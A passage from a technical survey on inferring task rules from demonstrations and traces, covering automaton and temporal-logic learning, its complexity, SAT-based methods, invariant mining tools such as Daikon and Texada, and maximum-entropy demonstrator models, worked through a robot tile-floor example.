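A characteristic sample for a given rule and algorithm is a finite set of labelled traces from which the algorithm returns exactly that rule, no matter how many other correctly labelled traces we add. Angluin's characteristic sets are different because they contain only acceptable traces. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that always returns an automaton consistent with its sample. If the sample includes a characteristic sample for the true automaton, the algorithm returns that automaton, though the state names may differ. RPNI has a similar guarantee.

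To build such a sample, we take a shortest trace to each state, along with every one-step extension of it. We then add to each of these traces every ending needed to tell the states apart, and label the results. The teacher's automaton has the states dry, wet and violated, and the shortest traces to them are the empty trace, "water" and "water, charger". Two endings are enough, because adding nothing separates violated from the other two states and adding a charger separates dry from wet. With five kinds of tile, counting plain floor, this gives 29 different traces, none longer than four steps.

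That is a small number of labels for an exact result, but a log of demonstrations would not contain them. "Water, charger, dryer, charger", for example, continues after the robot has broken the rule. The algorithm also cannot determine whether its sample is characteristic. If it isn't, as with the four traces above, it still returns an automaton that fits and gives no warning. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) studies the corresponding question for temporal logic, namely when a finite set of labelled examples singles out one formula within a class.

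### Why the smallest rule is hard to find

Characteristic samples are easy cases. For arbitrary samples, the decision problem is whether some automaton with at most k states correctly labels every trace in given finite sets of accepted and rejected traces. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) credits Gold and Angluin, both in 1978, with proving that finding the smallest such automaton is NP-hard. The decision problem is NP-complete, which means we can check a proposed automaton quickly, but a fast general method for finding one would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

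*Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (2022) notes that Gold stated the relevant results for Mealy machines, which produce an output at every step and can need fewer states than an ordinary automaton for the same language. Later authors cited or adapted his construction for automata that read only two symbols, but those adaptations fail. The 2022 paper gives a new proof that the result holds for such automata.

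Even a nearly smallest automaton is hard to find in the worst case. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton whose size is within any fixed polynomial of the smallest. If the smallest has k states, this rules out guarantees of k² states, k³ states and so on. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* shows that, for a sample of total size n, it is NP-hard to come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest automaton, for any constant ε above zero. The prefix tree already comes within a factor of about n, so under the same assumption no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a much better result.

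Restricting the sample may not make the problem easier either. *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) shows that it remains NP-complete when all the labelled traces are beginnings of one long trace, as they would be if the teacher watched a single run and gave a verdict after every step.

For temporal formulas, the difficulty depends on which operators the learner may use. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, consider formulas built from "eventually", "always", "next", "and" and "or", without "not" or "until". Learning is possible in polynomial time if the allowed operators include none of these four pairs:

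- "next" and "and"
- "next" and "or"
- "eventually" and "and"
- "always" and "or"

Finding the smallest formula is NP-complete with any of these pairs of operators, even with only two or three symbols. When "next" and "and" are the only operators, a fast algorithm can find a formula at most three times as large as the smallest, but no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the smallest size unless P = NP.

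Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, cover the remaining operators. They prove that learning is NP-complete whenever the formula may make unlimited use of an operator that joins two subformulas, such as "or" or "until". Their traces are infinite but eventually repeat, several propositions can hold at one step, and the list of propositions is part of the problem. With "or" as the only operator, the problem is NP-complete in this setting but solvable in polynomial time in that of Mascle and colleagues, where each step is a single symbol.

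In the case of "or", the proof uses the known NP-hard problem of finding the smallest committee that includes at least one member of each of several groups. We give each person a proposition. For each group we write an acceptable trace in which exactly its members' propositions hold at every step, and we add one unacceptable trace in which no proposition ever holds. A formula can distinguish a group's trace from the unacceptable one only if it mentions a member of that group, so the propositions in any formula that fits form a valid committee. Joining the propositions of a smallest committee with "or" therefore gives a smallest formula that fits.

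Bordais and colleagues also found that learning LTL takes only logarithmic memory, and hence polynomial time, if we fix in advance how many times the formula may use operators that join two subformulas. The size-8 version of the teacher's rule uses two such operators, "→" and "until", so an observer with good reason to cap the number at two could search for it in polynomial time.

### Handing the search to a solver

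NP-complete problems can still be manageable in practice. A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a formula of propositional logic and looks for true-or-false values for its variables that make the formula true. Modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) introduced a way to learn temporal formulas with SAT solvers, without templates. They describe the method for infinite repeating traces, but it also works for finite ones.

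The algorithm first asks whether any formula of size 1 fits the labels, then size 2, and so on. For each size n it writes a propositional formula that has a solution exactly when some temporal formula of size n fits. The variables describe an unknown formula with n numbered parts:

- one set of variables gives each part's label, which is either a proposition or an operator
- another set gives the parts it applies to, which must have lower numbers
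- a third set records, for each trace, whether each part is true at each step

The constraints require every part to have exactly one label and the truth values to obey the meaning of the operators. For example, a part labelled "next" is true at a step exactly when the part it applies to is true at the following step. The constraints also require part n, the whole formula, to be true at the first step of every accepted trace and false at the first step of every rejected one.

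On the four traces from the tile floor, the solver finds no solution of size 1, 2 or 3. At size 4 it could return the following solution, shown for the accepted trace "water, dryer, charger".

| Part | Label | Step 1 (water) | Step 2 (dryer) | Step 3 (charger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dryer | false | true | false |
| 2 | next, applied to part 1 | true | false | false |
| 3 | water | true | false | false |
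| 4 | part 3 → part 2 | true | true | true |

The solver could equally well return "water → eventually dryer". Neider and Gavran express no preference among the smallest formulas, so the choice depends on how the solver searches. However, we can exclude the formula it found and run the solver again to get another. An observer trying to recover someone's intention should do this, because a list of tied formulas shows what the labels don't determine.

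The search always ends as long as no trace is labeled both accepted and rejected. For any accepted trace and any rejected trace, some formula describes the first step where they differ, and we can combine these formulas into one that fits the whole sample. Such a formula only restates the sample and is useless for judging new traces. Neider and Gavran look for the smallest formula to avoid this, and because people find small formulas easier to read. Neither reason implies that the smallest formula is the one a person has in mind.

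The tests used 192 samples of between 50 and 5,000 traces, generated from common patterns such as "always p", with an unrelated proposition added. The solver often ran out of time on samples of more than about 2,000 traces. A second algorithm runs the solver on small subsets of the traces and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree. With subsets chosen by groups of three, it finished all 192 samples, taking 21 seconds on average. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times the size of the smallest possible ones, though about 70% were the same size. One of the formulas learned from a small subset was often the original pattern, so a few traces can be enough when the true rule is short and the traces are random, unlike a teacher's.

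### When every trace is acceptable

If the sample contains no rejected traces, the smallest rule is always the one that accepts every trace, which is the formula "true" or an automaton whose only state is accepting.

Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, use size only as a limit. Among the rules of size at most n that accept every demonstration, they look for one whose set of accepted traces does not strictly contain that of any other candidate. Florent Avellaneda and Alexandre Petrenko had proposed this for automata in 2018. Several rules can meet this condition, because two sets of traces may overlap without either containing the other. The algorithm returns only one of these rules.

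For automata, the algorithm starts with one that accepts every trace. It then uses a SAT solver to find another automaton of at most n states that accepts all the demonstrations but a strictly smaller set of traces. It repeats this until no such automaton exists. The solver has to find a trace that the old automaton accepts and the new one rejects, and it only needs to check traces of up to n² steps. For LTLf formulas the corresponding limit is 2^(2^(n+1)), which is far too large to search, so Roy and colleagues checked only traces of up to eight steps in their experiments. With this shorter limit, the result is no longer guaranteed to be minimal.

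The size limit matters a lot on the tile floor. Suppose the observer has only the two accepted traces, "floor, charger" and "water, dryer, charger".

- With a limit of one state, the learner returns "anything goes".
- With a limit of five states, it can build an automaton that accepts the two demonstrated traces and nothing else. This is the smallest possible set, so it returns that automaton, which forbids the robot even to cross two floor tiles before charging.
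- With a limit of three states, the size of the teacher's own automaton, it still won't return hers. The dry and wet automaton from the merging example has three states once we add one for rejected traces, and it accepts only some of the traces she accepts.

In all three cases the learner works as defined. More varied demonstrations would rule out the automata that are too narrow, but the observer still has to choose the limit in advance.

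Roy and colleagues first tested their automaton learner on 28 random automata, with 1,000 accepted traces from each. It needed about a seventh as many rounds as the older method but took about as long. They then generated 10,000 accepted traces from each of 12 common formulas. The faster of their two formula learners returned a rule at least as strict as the true one for five of the 12, and the slower one did so for three. In the remaining cases, the learned formula accepted some trace that the true one rejects. The experiment shows the speed of the search more clearly than its success in recovering the right rule.

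They also used 10,000 traces from a simulated drone. In one learned formula, the drone either always glides or never does, and in another, a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. The second may well describe how the drone turns, but nothing in the traces indicates that anyone intended it as a rule.

### Merging under a safety rule

State merging can also work without rejected traces if, like Horning's method, it uses how often each demonstration occurs. A probabilistic automaton assigns a probability to each transition and to stopping in each state, and it accepts every trace whose probability is above zero. The learner builds a prefix tree that counts how many demonstrations pass through each state, then merges two states if they meet a statistical criterion.

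Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, tried this on the tile world, using five demonstrations from earlier work by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. A setting, α, controls how readily the algorithm merges states. With α at 0.4, the learned automaton required the robot to reach a charger and to visit a dryer if it got wet. It also required the robot to step straight from the dryer onto the charger, because every demonstration with a dryer in it happened to include that step. Learning took less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the earlier method. The earlier method searched through formulas without a "next" operator, so it couldn't express this extra requirement.

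With α at 4, the algorithm merged too much. The resulting automaton required only that the robot reach a charger, and allowed it to touch lava or charge while wet. The same five demonstrations gave a reasonable rule at one value of α and a dangerous one at another, and how to choose α is an open problem.

Watanabe and colleagues dealt with this by giving the learner a safety rule in advance. The robot must never touch lava, and after touching water it must not charge until it has crossed a dryer or spent ten steps on empty floor. They compared two ways to apply this rule, both with α set to 4.

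| Method | How it applies the safety rule | Result | Average error in trace probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-processing | Learns first, then removes the unsafe traces | 13 states and 36 transitions | 1.65 × 10⁻³ |
| Pre-processing | Labels each state with the matching state of the safety automaton and merges only states with the same label | A small automaton that includes the charging task | 7.42 × 10⁻⁵ |

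Pre-processing was more accurate because it didn't have to remove traces afterwards and rescale the remaining probabilities. In further tests with more demonstrations, pre-processing was slower but again produced smaller and more accurate automata, none of which broke the safety rule.

This success is partly circular for an observer trying to recover the teacher's rule, because the safety rule already contained the ban on charging while wet. Somebody had to know about the ban before learning began. The method is useful when a few rules are known and the rest of the task isn't, but it can't show that the demonstrations revealed the known rules.

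*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) avoids the work of merging by assuming more about the task. Its algorithm finds sub-goals by clustering situations that recur across demonstrations, and each state of the automaton stands for the set of sub-goals completed so far. Two demonstrations that complete the same sub-goals in different orders therefore end in the same state. This suits assembly work, where a robot may place the red block or the yellow one first. If water, dryer and charger were the sub-goals, though, the algorithm wouldn't suit the teacher's rule, because it would record each sub-goal only once. The acceptable run "dryer, water, dryer, charger" would become "dryer, water, charger", which she forbids.

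### Traces recorded or labelled wrongly

The methods for labelled traces described so far require a formula that fits every label, even a mistaken one. If the teacher accidentally accepts "water, charger", the learner discards her true rule and may return a larger formula that treats the mistake as an exception. The standard remedy is to look for the smallest formula that misclassifies no more than a chosen fraction κ of the traces. This replaces the SAT problem with an optimisation problem, in which the solver may break some constraints for a penalty. If κ is set too high, the learner can dismiss the few traces that would have revealed a rare exception.

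A recording can also be wrong even when its label is right. If the robot crosses water, a dryer and then a charger, but its sensor misses the dryer, the log contains "water, floor, charger", marked acceptable. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) handles such errors with the Hamming distance, which here is the number of facts that differ between two traces of the same length. It groups each recorded trace with all the traces within distance k of it. With four propositions and three steps, a group with k = 1 has 13 members: the recorded trace and one for each of the 12 facts that could be wrong. The learned formula has to classify at least one member correctly in all but at most a fraction κ of the groups. The group around "water, floor, charger" includes the true trace, "water, dryer, charger", so the teacher's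 rule fits again.

These groups make the data less informative. Any formula that fits the recorded traces also fits their groups, so at the same κ the smallest formula is never larger than before. The method can keep a true rule that a faulty recording would have excluded, but it also allows more small competing formulas to fit.

In the first experiment, the true rule for a heating and cooling system was "always, if the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step". Fahim and colleagues corrupted the traces in four ways, with k = 1 and κ = 0.25. They compared their method with an existing learner that tolerates wrong labels but not wrong recordings, and with a version of that learner whose formula had to mention air conditioning and occupancy. Their method returned a convoluted formula in one case and "always, if the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied" in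 the other three. This last formula reverses the direction of the true rule and leaves out both the temperature and the delay, but it is closer to the true rule than the original learner's results, such as "next hot". The modified learner found the same formula in one of the four cases.

They then tried six common patterns, with κ between 0.14 and 0.25.

| True rule | Existing learner, modified | Fahim and colleagues |
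|---|---|---|
| G(x₁ → G x₀) | x₁ → G x₀ | G(x₁ → x₀) |
| F x₁ → (¬x₀ U x₁) | (x₀ → x₁) U x₁ | ¬x₀ U x₁ |
| G ¬x₀ | ¬x₀ | ¬x₀ |
| (G ¬x₀) ∨ F(x₀ ∧ F x₁) | x₁ → X x₀ | (x₁ → x₀) U x₀ |
| F x₀ | x₀ | x₀ |
| F x₁ → (x₀ U x₁) | x₀ U x₁ | x₀ U x₁ |

The researchers count their method as recovering part of the temporal structure in five of the six cases. It returned the same formula as the modified learner in three of them, but never one equivalent to the true rule. It was also slower, taking up to 30.5 seconds compared with at most 6. For "never x₀" it returned a formula that only checks the first step. On the tile floor, the same mistake would turn "never touch lava" into "don't start on lava".

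## Mining logs for properties that always held

Invariant mining gives the observer a list of properties, whereas searching for the smallest formula with a satisfiability solver gives one rule that fits the labels. A miner fills in templates, such as "x is never 0" or "x is always followed by y", in every possible way and reports each resulting property that no recorded run violated. It needs no rejected traces, and nobody has to choose among properties that fit equally well, because the list can include them all.

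Joining all the surviving properties with "and" gives the strictest rule that the templates can express and that every recorded run satisfies. Mining produces this rule as a guess at the intended one, so the guess also includes any other properties that happened to hold in those runs.

Software engineers developed invariant mining to recover the unwritten specifications of programs. Nearly all the evidence about it comes from software, where test runs take the place of demonstrations.

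### How Daikon builds its list

The best-known miner is Daikon, which Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) describe in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*. Daikon looks for properties of a program's variables at fixed points in the code, such as the start and end of a procedure.

1. Instrument the program, which means adding instructions that write out the variables' values at those points, and run it on a set of test inputs.
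2. Put every variable, pair of variables and triple of variables into every template that suits them. The templates include x = a, a ≤ x ≤ b, x ≠ 0, y = ax + b and "this list is in order".
3. Go through the recorded values and discard each property at its first counterexample.
4. Suppress properties that others imply. If x = 5 always holds, there is no need to report that x is odd.
5. Report a remaining property only if it would be unlikely to hold by chance.

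*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a version of Daikon with 75 templates. Skipping redundant properties reduced the number Daikon had to check by 99%.

One early test of Daikon used a textbook program that adds up the N numbers in an array. The researchers ran the program on 100 random arrays, each with between 7 and 13 numbers. Daikon reported that the result equals the sum of the array, as the textbook specifies. It also reported that N equals the length of the array, which the program requires but the textbook's author had left out. A third property, that N lies between 7 and 13, was true only because of the arrays the researchers had chosen. All three held in every run, so it was impossible to tell from the traces alone which ones the author intended. When the researchers used arrays of more varied lengths, Daikon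 no longer reported the third property.

The same thing would happen on the tile floor. If the log records the robot's wetness and battery level whenever it reaches a charger, Daikon might report that the robot is never wet there and that its battery is never above 40%. The first property may come from the teacher's rule, and the second from the length of her usual route.

### Testing for coincidence

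A property can survive simply because the log is short. Suppose x has r equally likely values, one of which is 0. The probability that s independent samples all miss 0 is

(1 − 1/r)^s.

Daikon reports "x is never 0" only if this probability is below a limit that the user sets, which was 0.01 in the 2001 experiments.

For example, let x be the row in which the robot charges, with ten rows numbered from −5 to 4 and the door in row 0. After 20 charges, none of them in row 0, the probability is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so Daikon would not report that the robot never charges in row 0. After 43 such charges, the probability is still just above 0.01. The 44th lowers it to about 0.0097, and Daikon would then report the property.

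This figure measures how surprising the log would be if the values were random. Ernst and colleagues warn that it doesn't measure how likely the property is to be true of all inputs. The teacher may be keeping the doorway clear, but a row with no charger would pass the test just as easily. People also rarely choose evenly among the options, so a row that is merely out of the way will soon pass too.

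The number of properties also matters. If a million properties have no basis except chance, a limit of 0.01 could let through about ten thousand of them. Ernst and colleagues therefore recommend a much smaller limit in practice.

### Templates about order

Daikon's templates describe values at one point in a program, but the teacher's rule is about the order of events, so it needs temporal templates. *General LTL Specification Mining* (Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh, 2015) presents Texada, a miner that accepts any formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) as a template. Texada comes with 67 templates, including "x is always followed by y", or G(x → XF y).

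Their example is a log of four login sessions with four kinds of event: login attempt, guest login, authentication failed and authorised. Two different events can fill the template in 12 ways. Eleven of the resulting rules fail in at least one session. The remaining rule is "a guest login is always followed by authorised", but the log contains only two guest logins.

This template produces 12 properties on the tile floor, and none of them is the teacher's rule. "Water is always followed by a dryer" is close, but it rejects a run in which the robot gets wet and stops for the day, and it accepts "water, charger, dryer", which she forbids. Expressing her rule requires a template with three blanks, "after x, no z until y, if y ever comes". Suppose the observer applies this template to three runs.

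- floor, charger
- water, dryer, charger
- water, floor, dryer, charger

Four kinds of tile give 24 ways to fill the blanks, and 13 of the resulting properties hold in all three runs. One of them is the teacher's rule, "after water, no charger until a dryer". The teacher wants none of the other 12, which include "after a dryer, no water until a charger" and "after a charger, no floor until water". Six of those 12 hold only because every recording stops at the charger.

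### Support, confidence and vacuous truth

If a log contains no alarms, the properties "every alarm is answered" and "no alarm is ever answered" both hold, because the log has no alarm that could violate either one. Logicians call such properties vacuously true.

Texada's statistics make this visible. Lemieux and colleagues first considered counting every step at which the inner part of a property was true, but then a log with no alarms would support both properties at every step. They decided to count only the steps at which the property could have failed, and defined three quantities:

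- support potential is the number of steps at which the property could have failed
- support is the number of those steps at which it held
- confidence is support divided by support potential, or 1 if both are zero

| Log | Support potential | Support | Confidence in "every alarm is answered" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 alarms, all answered | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 40 alarms, 39 answered | 40 | 39 | 0.975 |
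| 1 alarm, answered | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No alarms | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Confidence alone can't distinguish the first log from the last. *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner* (Lemieux and Beschastnikh, 2015) describes a tool that, by default, requires a confidence of 1 but no support. Texada takes event names from the log, so it would not propose a property about alarms if the log contained none. But it normally applies its thresholds to each trace separately, so a trace without alarms passes automatically. An optional setting removes vacuous properties by requiring a support of at least 1.

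Support doesn't show that anyone intended a property, though. Lemieux and Beschastnikh mined a log of 87 runs of a stack, a data structure that returns the most recently added item first. The log had 654 additions and 402 removals. Texada reported that no run added an item before calling the operation that removes one. Hardly anyone would want this rule, since it requires trying to remove an item from a new stack before adding any. The pattern presumably came from the program that called the stack's operations.

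### When the recorded runs contain mistakes

Daikon discards a property at the first counterexample, so one faulty run can remove an intended property. This happened when two programmers were extending a 563-line text-replacement program. They believed that one index was always less than another, but Daikon reported only that it was less than or equal to it. They looked up the runs where the two were equal and found that the program wrote past the end of an array. Nobody seems to have noticed this bug before, despite a suite of 5,542 tests.

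If the wind pushes a wet robot onto a charger even once on the tile floor, the teacher's rule disappears from the list. One remedy is to accept a confidence slightly below 1. Ammons, Bodík and Larus used a related idea in *Mining Specifications* (2002) to learn automata from programs that contained errors, assuming that common behaviour is often correct.

Their miner records how programs call a shared software library, for example to open, use and close a network connection. It cuts the record into short sequences of related calls and learns a probabilistic automaton from them by merging states. A component called the corer then deletes the transitions that a run is unlikely to use. The corer calculates the probability that a run uses each transition at all, because every run may pass once through an essential first step but thousands of times round a loop, and raw counts would make the first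 step look rare.

Ammons and colleagues tested the miner on programs for X11, a system for displaying windows on a screen. One X11 convention for cutting and pasting is that a program claiming ownership of the selected material must pass on the time of the event that prompted the claim. The miner failed to find this rule from all the traces together, because there were few of them and several broke it. There were also too few for the corer to work.

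The researchers therefore relied on an expert as well as the miner. The miner learned a first automaton from one program, and the researchers checked each later program against the current automaton. If a program failed, the expert decided whether to broaden the automaton by adding the program's trace to the training set.

| Result of checking a later program | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| Passed, so the expert had nothing to inspect | 4 |
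| Failed because the learned rule was too narrow | 6 |
| Failed because of a harmless exception to the official rule | 3 |
| Failed because of a bug | 2 |

The final automaton closely matched the official rule, and the process exposed two real bugs, but someone had to pick those out from the 11 failures. The expert could also compare each case with a written rule, which an observer on the tile floor doesn't have. The researchers later found that the corer would have chosen differently from the expert for five of the 27 states.

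Relying on frequency can produce the wrong rule. If the teacher allows wet charging when the battery is almost flat, and this happens once in 200 runs, the corer may well delete the exception. It would also keep in the rule a mistake that she makes in most runs.

### How many mined properties are true in general

Published figures for Daikon vary widely. In experiments that Ernst and colleagues summarised in 2007, a verification tool could use the program's code to prove over 95% of the properties Daikon reported. Daikon also reported over 90% of the properties that the tool needed for its proofs.

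A more recent evaluation was much less favourable. In *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026) took 50 properties that Daikon had inferred for six widely used Java projects. Two reviewers judged each property without knowing which tool had produced it, and a third settled disagreements. They counted a property as valid if it followed from the meaning of the code and the programmer's expressed intent. Only 12 were valid, so 76% were spurious.

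The two results come from different programs and test suites, and they measure different things. A tool may prove that a variable is always below 100 even if nobody cares whether it is. For recovering intentions, the reviewers' standard is more relevant, although 50 properties is a small sample and Daikon had only partial traces for three of the projects. If about three quarters of the 498,100 properties Daikon reported across the six projects are spurious, sorting through them by hand would be impractical.

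### Language models as proposers

The 2026 study was mainly a test of a new miner, Oca, which replaces the templates with a language model. The model reads a method (a procedure in a Java program) and a description of the code around it, then proposes up to five properties for the method's start and up to five for its end. Oca inserts these into the program, runs the existing tests and discards any property that turns out to be false. It also disables any that make a test fail or stop the program from finishing.

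The reviewers judged 50 Oca properties and found only nine (18%) spurious. Michael Ernst, who led the development of Daikon, is one of Oca's creators. For one method that converts data between types, Oca found that the method returns the original object whenever that object already has a suitable type. Daikon reported only that the method leaves one of the object's fields unchanged, which does not indicate what the method is for.

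The language model probably does better because it can use names and comments, which the runs don't contain and which often show what a programmer was trying to do. When Arvan and colleagues gave the model recorded inputs and outputs instead of the description of the surrounding code, some of its proposals depended on the particular values in those runs.

They also tested whether mined properties could expose 25 known bugs. Each tool mined properties from the faulty version, using only tests that did not reveal the bug. A property counted as a success if the faulty version violated it on the bug-revealing tests and the corrected version never did. This is a fairly direct test of intention, because the developers' correction shows what they wanted. In one case, both tools inferred that a sum of squared errors is never negative, but a rounding error in the faulty version made the sum about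 −7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Oca exposed nine of the bugs and Daikon four. However, five of Oca's nine came from a single project, and on the other four projects Oca exposed four bugs and Daikon three. The bugs and their fixes are also public, so the language model may have seen some of them in training. Arvan and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Madeline Endres and colleagues in which language models used written documentation to produce postconditions, which are properties that should hold when a method finishes. Those postconditions would have detected 64 of 525 bugs.

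A long list of properties can do harm even if all of them held in the runs. *SemLoc* (2026) uses properties to locate faulty lines of code. Language models supplied an average of 3.4 properties per program, and Daikon supplied 78. The language models' properties ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of programs, compared with 3.8% for Daikon's. This comparison favours the language models because they were given the failing tests, while Daikon had only the successful ones. But adding Daikon's properties to those of one language model lowered that model's score from 38.4% to 31.1%, because the extra properties raised alarms in the wrong places.

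A stricter check is possible when the code is available. In *Quokka* (2025), a language model proposes properties of loops and a verifier checks whether they hold in every possible run. This eliminates properties that hold only in the tests, but it can't show that anyone intended the properties that remain. It also requires source code, which an observer of the teacher doesn't have.

### From a summary of runs to a claim about intention

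A mined list summarizes the recorded runs. Ernst and colleagues note that it reflects a program's goal, its implementation and the inputs chosen for it. A list mined from the teacher's runs similarly reflects her rule, her habits and the floor she works on. The observer can report that in 500 runs the robot never charged while wet. To conclude that the teacher forbids it, the observer needs other evidence, such as written instructions or her verdict on a run that breaks the pattern, and can use later tests to check whether the rule is hers.

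The list does show which evidence is missing, because each mined property identifies a kind of run that the observer has never seen. If a program's tests produce the property "x > 0", for example, somebody should try zero and some negative numbers.

For the 13 properties from the tile floor, two verdicts would be very informative. The teacher would accept this run, since the robot reaches a charger and never charges while wet:

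"charger, floor, water, dryer, floor, charger, dryer, water, floor"

This run violates all 12 of the unwanted properties, so her acceptance would remove them all. She would never demonstrate such a pointless route, but she could easily judge it. The other run is "water, charger", which violates the only property left. If she accepts it, that property reflects only a habit or a feature of the floor. Her rejection would be the observer's first direct evidence that she forbids charging while wet.

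## Inferring a rule from how a person chooses to act

The methods so far check whether a candidate rule accepts the teacher's runs. But she chose each move in those runs over others she could have made. A demonstrator model is an assumption about how a person with a given rule chooses what to do. It lets the observer compare how probable her choices would be under each candidate rule.

Suppose the only lava tile is in a far corner of the floor. A robot moving at random would nearly always miss it, so a run that avoids it is very little evidence about the teacher's rule. If lava covered half the floor, random movement would usually end in it, and a run that avoids it would be good evidence that she means to. Both runs satisfy "never touch lava", so a consistency check can't distinguish them.

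The comparison with random movement also avoids a weakness of Daikon's test for coincidence. A robot moving at random can't charge in a row without a charger, so the runs don't support a rule against charging there.

### From success rates to a likelihood

In their 2017 paper on the tile world, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues derived a likelihood that needs only two numbers for each candidate rule:

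- q, the probability that a run satisfies the rule if the robot moves at random
- p, the probability that a run satisfies it if the demonstrator is in control

Many distributions over runs satisfy the rule at rate p. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one that requires no other assumptions about the demonstrator, so apart from the success rate, it is as close to random movement as possible.

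1. Let w(ξ) be the probability of the run ξ under random movement, and let φ(ξ) be 1 if the rule accepts ξ and 0 if it rejects it. The maximum-entropy distribution is w(ξ) × exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z, where λ and Z are constants.
2. Since φ(ξ) has only two possible values, this multiplies the random probability of every accepted run by one constant and that of every rejected run by another.
3. Accepted runs have a total probability of q under random movement and must have a total of p under the demonstrator, so their constant is p/q. The constant for rejected runs is (1 − p)/(1 − q).

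If k of n independent demonstrations satisfy the rule, their log likelihood compared with random movement is

k ln(p/q) + (n − k) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The observer doesn't know p and estimates it as k/n. The expression then gives a rule and its opposite the same score, because exchanging the accepted and rejected runs only swaps the two terms. If the demonstrator never touches lava, "touch lava at some point" scores as high as "never touch lava". The researchers therefore exclude any rule that the demonstrator satisfies less often than random movement does.

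### Twelve successful demonstrations

Suppose the teacher gives 12 demonstrations, and two candidate rules accept all of them, so p is 1 for both. Random movement satisfies the permissive rule half the time (q = 1/2) and the strict rule one time in twenty (q = 1/20). The likelihood of the demonstrations under each rule, relative to random movement, is (1/q)¹².

| Candidate | q | Likelihood compared with random movement | Natural logarithm |
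|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Permissive rule | 0.5 | 2¹² = 4,096 | 8.3 |
| Strict rule | 0.05 | 20¹² ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 35.9 |

If the observer first thought the two rules equally probable, the strict one is now a trillion times as probable as the permissive one. The search for the smallest rule kept returning the formula "true" when there were no rejected traces, but here no number of demonstrations makes that formula more probable.

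The model also allows for mistakes. If the twelfth run breaks the strict rule but not the permissive one, the estimate of p for the strict rule falls to 11/12 and its likelihood falls to about 6.9 × 10¹², which is still 1.7 billion times the likelihood of the permissive rule. A learner that required every run to satisfy the rule would discard the strict rule.

These figures are less decisive than they look. The calculation assumes the 12 runs are independent, which a person's runs may not be. It also compares each rule with random movement, which is a weak alternative. If the teacher drives over the dryer only out of habit, the model supports a rule requiring it just as strongly as if the teacher intended it, because random movement is unlikely to produce that behavior in either case.

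The preference for strict rules has no limit either. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if several rules accept the same demonstrations and each is narrower than the next, the narrowest always scores highest. So a rule that accepted only the 12 recorded runs would outscore any sensible candidate. The observer has to exclude such rules from the candidates or give them a low prior probability.

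However, an observer using this model can recognise a pattern that the surroundings impose. If a dryer stands in the only doorway to the charger, q is 1 for the rule against charging while wet, so the runs do not support that rule. This works only if the observer has an accurate model of the floor.

Calculating q exactly is a counting problem that is, in general, at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. But because the narrowest rule in each such group is the best candidate, the algorithm can skip the rest. In the experiment with five demonstrations, it calculated q for 172 of the 930 candidates and returned exactly the rule against charging while wet. The candidates included this correct rule as well as odd alternatives, such as a rule that the robot must be wet before it enters lava.

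### Choosing without knowing what the wind will do

The 2017 formula scores whole runs, including the parts that the demonstrator doesn't control. Suppose the robot can reach the charger by a safe route or by a short cut where the wind blows the robot into lava one time in four. Since a quarter of the short-cut runs fail, a demonstrator who succeeds in 97.5% of her runs must take the short cut in 10% of them.

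The maximum-entropy formula predicts that she takes it in 44% of her runs and that only 6% of those end in lava. The formula raises the probability of every successful run, including those that succeed by luck, as if she knew in advance when the wind would blow.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* corrects this by making each choice depend only on what has happened so far. At the end of a run, the value V is θ if the rule accepts the run and 0 if it doesn't. The method then works backwards. For each history h and possible action a,

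- Q(h, a) is the average of V over the possible results of the action
- V(h) = ln Σₐ exp(Q(h, a))
- the probability of choosing a is exp(Q(h, a) − V(h)).

The model now averages over the wind's effects in the ordinary way, and only the demonstrator's own choices favour success. The rationality coefficient θ sets how strongly they do. When θ is 0, she moves at random, and as θ grows, she approaches the best possible policy. The algorithm adjusts θ until the predicted success rate matches the observed one. The earlier formula is still suitable if the result of each action is certain, or if the demonstrator decides on every move in advance.

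Working backwards through every possible history would take time exponential in the length of a run. The method avoids this by merging histories that lead to the same verdict whenever the same actions and winds follow. The resulting diagram grows only linearly with the length of the run.

The experiment tested the model on six unlabelled demonstrations of the full tile task, with a ten-step limit and a 1/32 chance of slipping left. In one of the six, the robot kept slipping and couldn't dry off in time. The table gives the log likelihood of all six demonstrations compared with random movement.

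| Candidate rule | Log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't charge while wet | −10 |
| Reach a charger | 5 |
| Avoid lava, and don't charge while wet | −2 |
| Avoid lava, and reach a charger | 4 |
| Reach a charger, and don't charge while wet | 15 |
| All three requirements | 27 |

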